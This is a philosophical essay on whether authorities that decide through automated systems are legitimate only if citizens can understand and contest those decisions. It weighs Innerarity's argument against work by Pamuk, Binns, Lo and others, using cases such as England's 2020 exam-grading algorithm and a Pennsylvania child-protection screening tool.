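A regulator that reads a lender's formula in confidence can protect an applicant who never sees it. Whether she has lost anything depends on what explanations are for. They help her correct mistakes, which a conscientious regulator could do on her behalf. Innerarity also has a political reason for wanting them, which is that citizens do not govern themselves if they cannot understand the decisions they live under. Put together from several of his works, the argument runs roughly like this:

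1. An authority is legitimate only if the citizens under it can understand and contest its decisions.
2. Automated systems now make, or help to make, many of these decisions.
3. Neither publishing a system nor explaining single decisions gives individual citizens the understanding they need.
4. Citizens can reach that understanding together if public institutions organise the work.
5. So an authority that decides through automated systems is legitimate only if such institutions exist.

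In the 2021 article, Innerarity raises doubts about disclosure and individual explanation, and argues that people can understand these systems only collectively. According to its summary, he takes ignorance as his starting point there, but the summary makes no claim about legitimacy. He links democracy to understanding in *No Democracy Without Comprehension*, which is about politics in general. There he describes a gap between the political competence that democracy expects of citizens and what they have, and says that democratisation widens it by making society more complex. Better-informed individuals, simplification and expert advice each close the gap only partly. He still rejects less democratic procedures and prefers to strengthen cooperation and the institutions that organise collective intelligence.

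Innerarity's demand that citizens be able to contest decisions is clearest in his report for UNESCO, *Inteligencia artificial y democracia* (2024). A real democracy, he writes, exists only where citizens are informed, have open channels of influence and can intervene in some way in decisions that affect them. As automated decisions multiply, governments therefore need procedures that would let people regard these decisions as democratic. Popular sovereignty can take the form of audits, transparency, explainability *or* contestability, so Innerarity treats explanation as one option among several. He adds that the principle has no force without institutions to apply it, and suggests civil-society organisations that monitor algorithms and ethics committees in companies and public bodies. Supervisors should be independent and able to act before a system is in use, because large companies can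 easily absorb fines and the harm is often impossible to undo. A company's own ethics committee is hardly independent, so it could at most assist the others. In his 2025 book, Innerarity calls this network of institutions an "architecture of justification and control".

### Authority without understanding

People accept many decisions they could not explain. Few citizens can follow the models behind a central bank's interest rate, but most would still call the bank legitimate because parliament gave it a mandate and can change it. Innerarity writes in the UNESCO report that the legitimacy of political decisions rests ultimately on free political will. If so, democracy may benefit when citizens understand decisions without requiring that they do.

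The best reply is that consent means little when people don't know what they are consenting to. A parliament that approves a system for allocating benefits without knowing whom it will refuse has not decided much. To decide properly, its members would need to know the system's purpose and effects, but not how millions of weights produce a score. The premise about legitimacy is much more plausible if "understand" means only knowing a system's purpose and effects.

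The premise that automated systems exercise authority fits BOSCO well but fits private lenders less well, because they cannot compel anyone to borrow. Innerarity's argument applies to lenders mainly because the state decides what data they may use and what they owe the people they refuse.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

Some philosophers object that supporters of explainable AI hold machines to a higher standard than people. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but she cannot observe the brain processes that produced it, and people are often mistaken about their own motives. Prejudicial press coverage seems to affect judges about as much as jurors. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's honesty. Yet in 2018 a committee of the House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy AI with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could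 give "a full and satisfactory explanation", even if this meant delaying the use of neural networks.

Like Esposito, the objectors see no reason to demand more of a machine than of a person. They draw on Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by its physics, by its design, and by beliefs and desires. People explain themselves by beliefs and desires, so a lender owes the applicant an account at a similar level, such as which factors counted and how heavily. The standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. They accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be fair if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

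This is a strong case against requiring every system to be open to inspection down to its weights, but it is weaker against Innerarity's argument, which asks for justification and control. Pamuk compares introducing a learned model to adopting a new policy, because the model finds patterns in data and attaches new advantages and disadvantages to them across a whole population. A loan officer who dislikes people from one street harms the applicants that officer sees, whereas a model that marks down a postcode does so at every branch. The model's human counterpart is therefore a legislator, and democracies already expect legislators to defend their rules in public. The objectors point out that a supreme court's rulings also bind millions of people, but supreme courts publish their reasons, so a single standard would still require the people behind the model to justify it. An applicant can also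 argue with an official in person, and Pamuk warns that automation removes this protection.

The objectors also cite a 1978 experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues had people ask to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed to a bare request, and 93 per cent agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. With twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference. People seem to examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake for them, which is encouraging for decisions about loans and benefits. Still, people can accept a poor explanation, so citizens need some way to test the reasons they receive.

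### Auditors and regulators

In *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*, Lo (2022) argues that opacity can even help democracy. The programmers of conventional software understand its logic far better than outsiders do. When no one understands a learned model, the company's engineers lose much of this advantage, and an auditor with the same access to the training process can judge the model about as well as they can. The training code is fairly short and relies on standard software libraries, so the auditor can concentrate on how the company collected and cleaned its data and on what the model predicts. For the same reason, a company would find it harder to refuse an audit by claiming its code is a trade secret. Lo wants governments to require such audits and doesn't think it is worth searching inside the model for reasons humans can read.

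Audits can begin before anyone understands how a network reaches its outputs. But company insiders know which data they discarded and which earlier versions failed, while outside auditors may not, and the data may be the company's most valuable secret. Recent progress in interpretability also makes it premature to give up on finding reasons inside the model, which an auditor may need to determine whether it uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity.

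An audit also needs a standard, and auditors may not agree on one. Pamuk describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses when someone reports that a child may be in danger. The tool combines records from health, housing, court, jail and other public services into a risk score, which call screeners weigh alongside their own judgment when deciding whether to send an investigator. The county was unusually open, publishing much of its data and method and commissioning outside evaluations and an ethics study. Researchers still reached different conclusions. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions, which the screeners had reduced only because they mistrusted the score, and another critic argued that the tool discriminated against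 the poor. In Pamuk's view, county officials never publicly justified their aims and trade-offs to the families most affected, and the dispute stayed among experts.

Paul de Laat, a Dutch philosopher, argued in 2018 that for now algorithmic systems should be fully transparent only to oversight bodies. He warns that wider disclosure could violate privacy, help people game the systems and weaken companies' competitive edge. These are good reasons to keep training records, and sometimes the exact weights, confidential, but not to hide a system's purpose, its error rates or its effects on different groups. The public can use this information, and disclosing it need not reveal anybody's data. Citizens also need it to check the oversight body, especially if its experts come from the industry. Pamuk notes that government agencies often depend on the firms that design their tools.

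### Public reason and system-level justification

Suppose an auditor reports that a lender marks applicants down for neglecting capital letters on the form. Online lenders have used signals like this because they correlate with repayment. An applicant who learns this understands the decision but may still think it absurd. Binns (2017) starts from such disagreements in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*.

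Binns defines accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to someone, with a possible sanction if that person finds the justification inadequate. This requires deciding whose standards count. Accountability would be a formality if lenders were judged by their own standards, but if each applicant's standards counted, one person with unusual views could reject the most accurate and careful system. Binns turns to public reason, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which requires people with power to justify its use by principles that all reasonable people could accept despite their other disagreements. A bank could not defend its scores by appealing to divine providence. It might appeal to equal treatment and widely accepted statistical findings, although reasonable people may dispute whether a correlation with no known cause is a good enough reason to refuse someone.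 The same test applies to complaints, so a tenant whom landlords used to favour because of his religion could not object when a fairer system took away that advantage.

Opacity matters less on this account than one might expect. If a company can say only that a neural network produced the result, its justification may fail by default. In other cases, the system's goal matters more than its mechanism. Binns suggests that people may learn more from knowing whether a search engine favours popularity or authenticity than from knowing exactly how it does so.

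Pamuk objects that public reason leaves citizens too passive, because they receive justifications that meet a standard of reasonableness but cannot dispute the standard itself politically. In an October 2025 article in the *Journal of Politics*, she proposes "system-level justifications" instead. Officials would have to explain why they chose a target for the system, how well they had trained it to meet that target, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. They could appeal to their own party's values, and citizens could reject the answer through hearings, protests and other political pressure.

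Pamuk's best example comes from England in 2020, when the pandemic forced the government to cancel school-leaving exams. The exams regulator used an algorithm to predict grades from each school's past results and the ranking of its pupils. Almost 40 per cent of pupils received lower grades than they had expected, and good pupils at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to earlier averages. Protests followed, and the head of the regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. Pamuk argues that the algorithm broke no law, and that the public condemned it for failing a political standard, fairness between state and private schools.

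The case supports Pamuk's view that people can judge a system by its aims and effects. It is weaker evidence that official justifications enabled them to do so, because hundreds of thousands of pupils got their grades on the same day and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. People who are refused loans cannot easily make a similar comparison.

Public reason would probably not have settled the dispute over grades. Any reasonable person could accept both keeping grades comparable from year to year and judging pupils by their own work. Someone had to choose between these aims, and Pamuk explains who should answer for the choice. Innerarity takes a similar view of the New York school-assignment system.

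Pamuk's account works less well for people who lack political power. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half, 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked. Pamuk would have the government disclose how it defined terms such as "pro-Hamas", whose speech it used to train the system and whether the system treats nationalities differently. But foreign students cannot vote, and a majority of voters might approve of the policy after hearing the answers. Public reason protects the students better, since it requires a justification that they too could reasonably accept. Pamuk leaves challenges over violated rights to the courts, so her account needs something like Binns's here.

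### What citizens would have to understand

Innerarity's argument uses "citizens" in two senses. The claim that people must be able to understand an authority they are under appeals to us because we imagine an individual facing a decision, like the refused borrower. The claim about institutions concerns citizens as a group, and nearly all of them may understand no more than before. The conclusion therefore follows only if collective understanding is enough for legitimacy, which Innerarity has to show.

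In his 2025 book, Innerarity observes that people increasingly hand decisions to machines and then try to control what they have handed over. He asks, in a sentence Urteaga quotes, to what extent and under what conditions we can understand delegation as control. He partly answers this in the UNESCO report. Algorithms can pursue goals but help little in choosing them, so he wants politics to decide what they optimise and always to be able to change it.

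Residents would need to know what the county wants the Pennsylvania child-protection tool to achieve, which families it tends to flag wrongly and who could withdraw it. They could leave the weights to specialists. The county would also have to keep enough experienced screeners to work without the tool, because otherwise nobody could withdraw it in practice, however well the public understood it. Ordinary people can acquire this modest understanding and use it to hold the experts to account.

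There is some older evidence that people can make such judgments. In 2021 Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported on two five-day citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability, and voted on which they preferred in four settings: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and dealing with offenders. They favoured accuracy over explainability in the two medical settings, but in the other two they valued explainability at least as much, partly because explanations could help people improve their prospects and help staff find bias.

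The kidney result is a problem for the view that legitimacy always requires an explanation. A health service exercises public authority when it allocates organs, and some of the patients it passes over will die, yet the jurors were willing to give up explanations for better matches. They decided this after five days of evidence and discussion, so they understood what they were giving up. Their decision is compatible with Innerarity's position if citizens may knowingly choose to do without explanations in a particular field and can later reverse that choice. However, thirty-six people cannot represent a whole country, and the organisers had fixed in advance a trade-off that designers can sometimes avoid.

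In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac proposes authorising boards of randomly selected citizens to govern the algorithms of large online platforms. This would limit the companies without giving governments too much control. The boards would also answer the complaint that only experts understand the algorithms, at least for their members, though everyone else would still have to rely on the boards. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has criticised such "shortcuts", in which most citizens defer blindly to a few, whether experts or a random sample. *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut* extends her criticism to government by algorithm, which reduces people's voice in politics and their opportunities to take part.

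Lafont's objection is serious, but it applies to blind deference. If a board publishes its reasons in ordinary language and parliament can overrule it, other citizens can dispute those reasons. The refused borrower would still need an explanation of her own, because a board that approved the lender's formula would not catch an error in her file.
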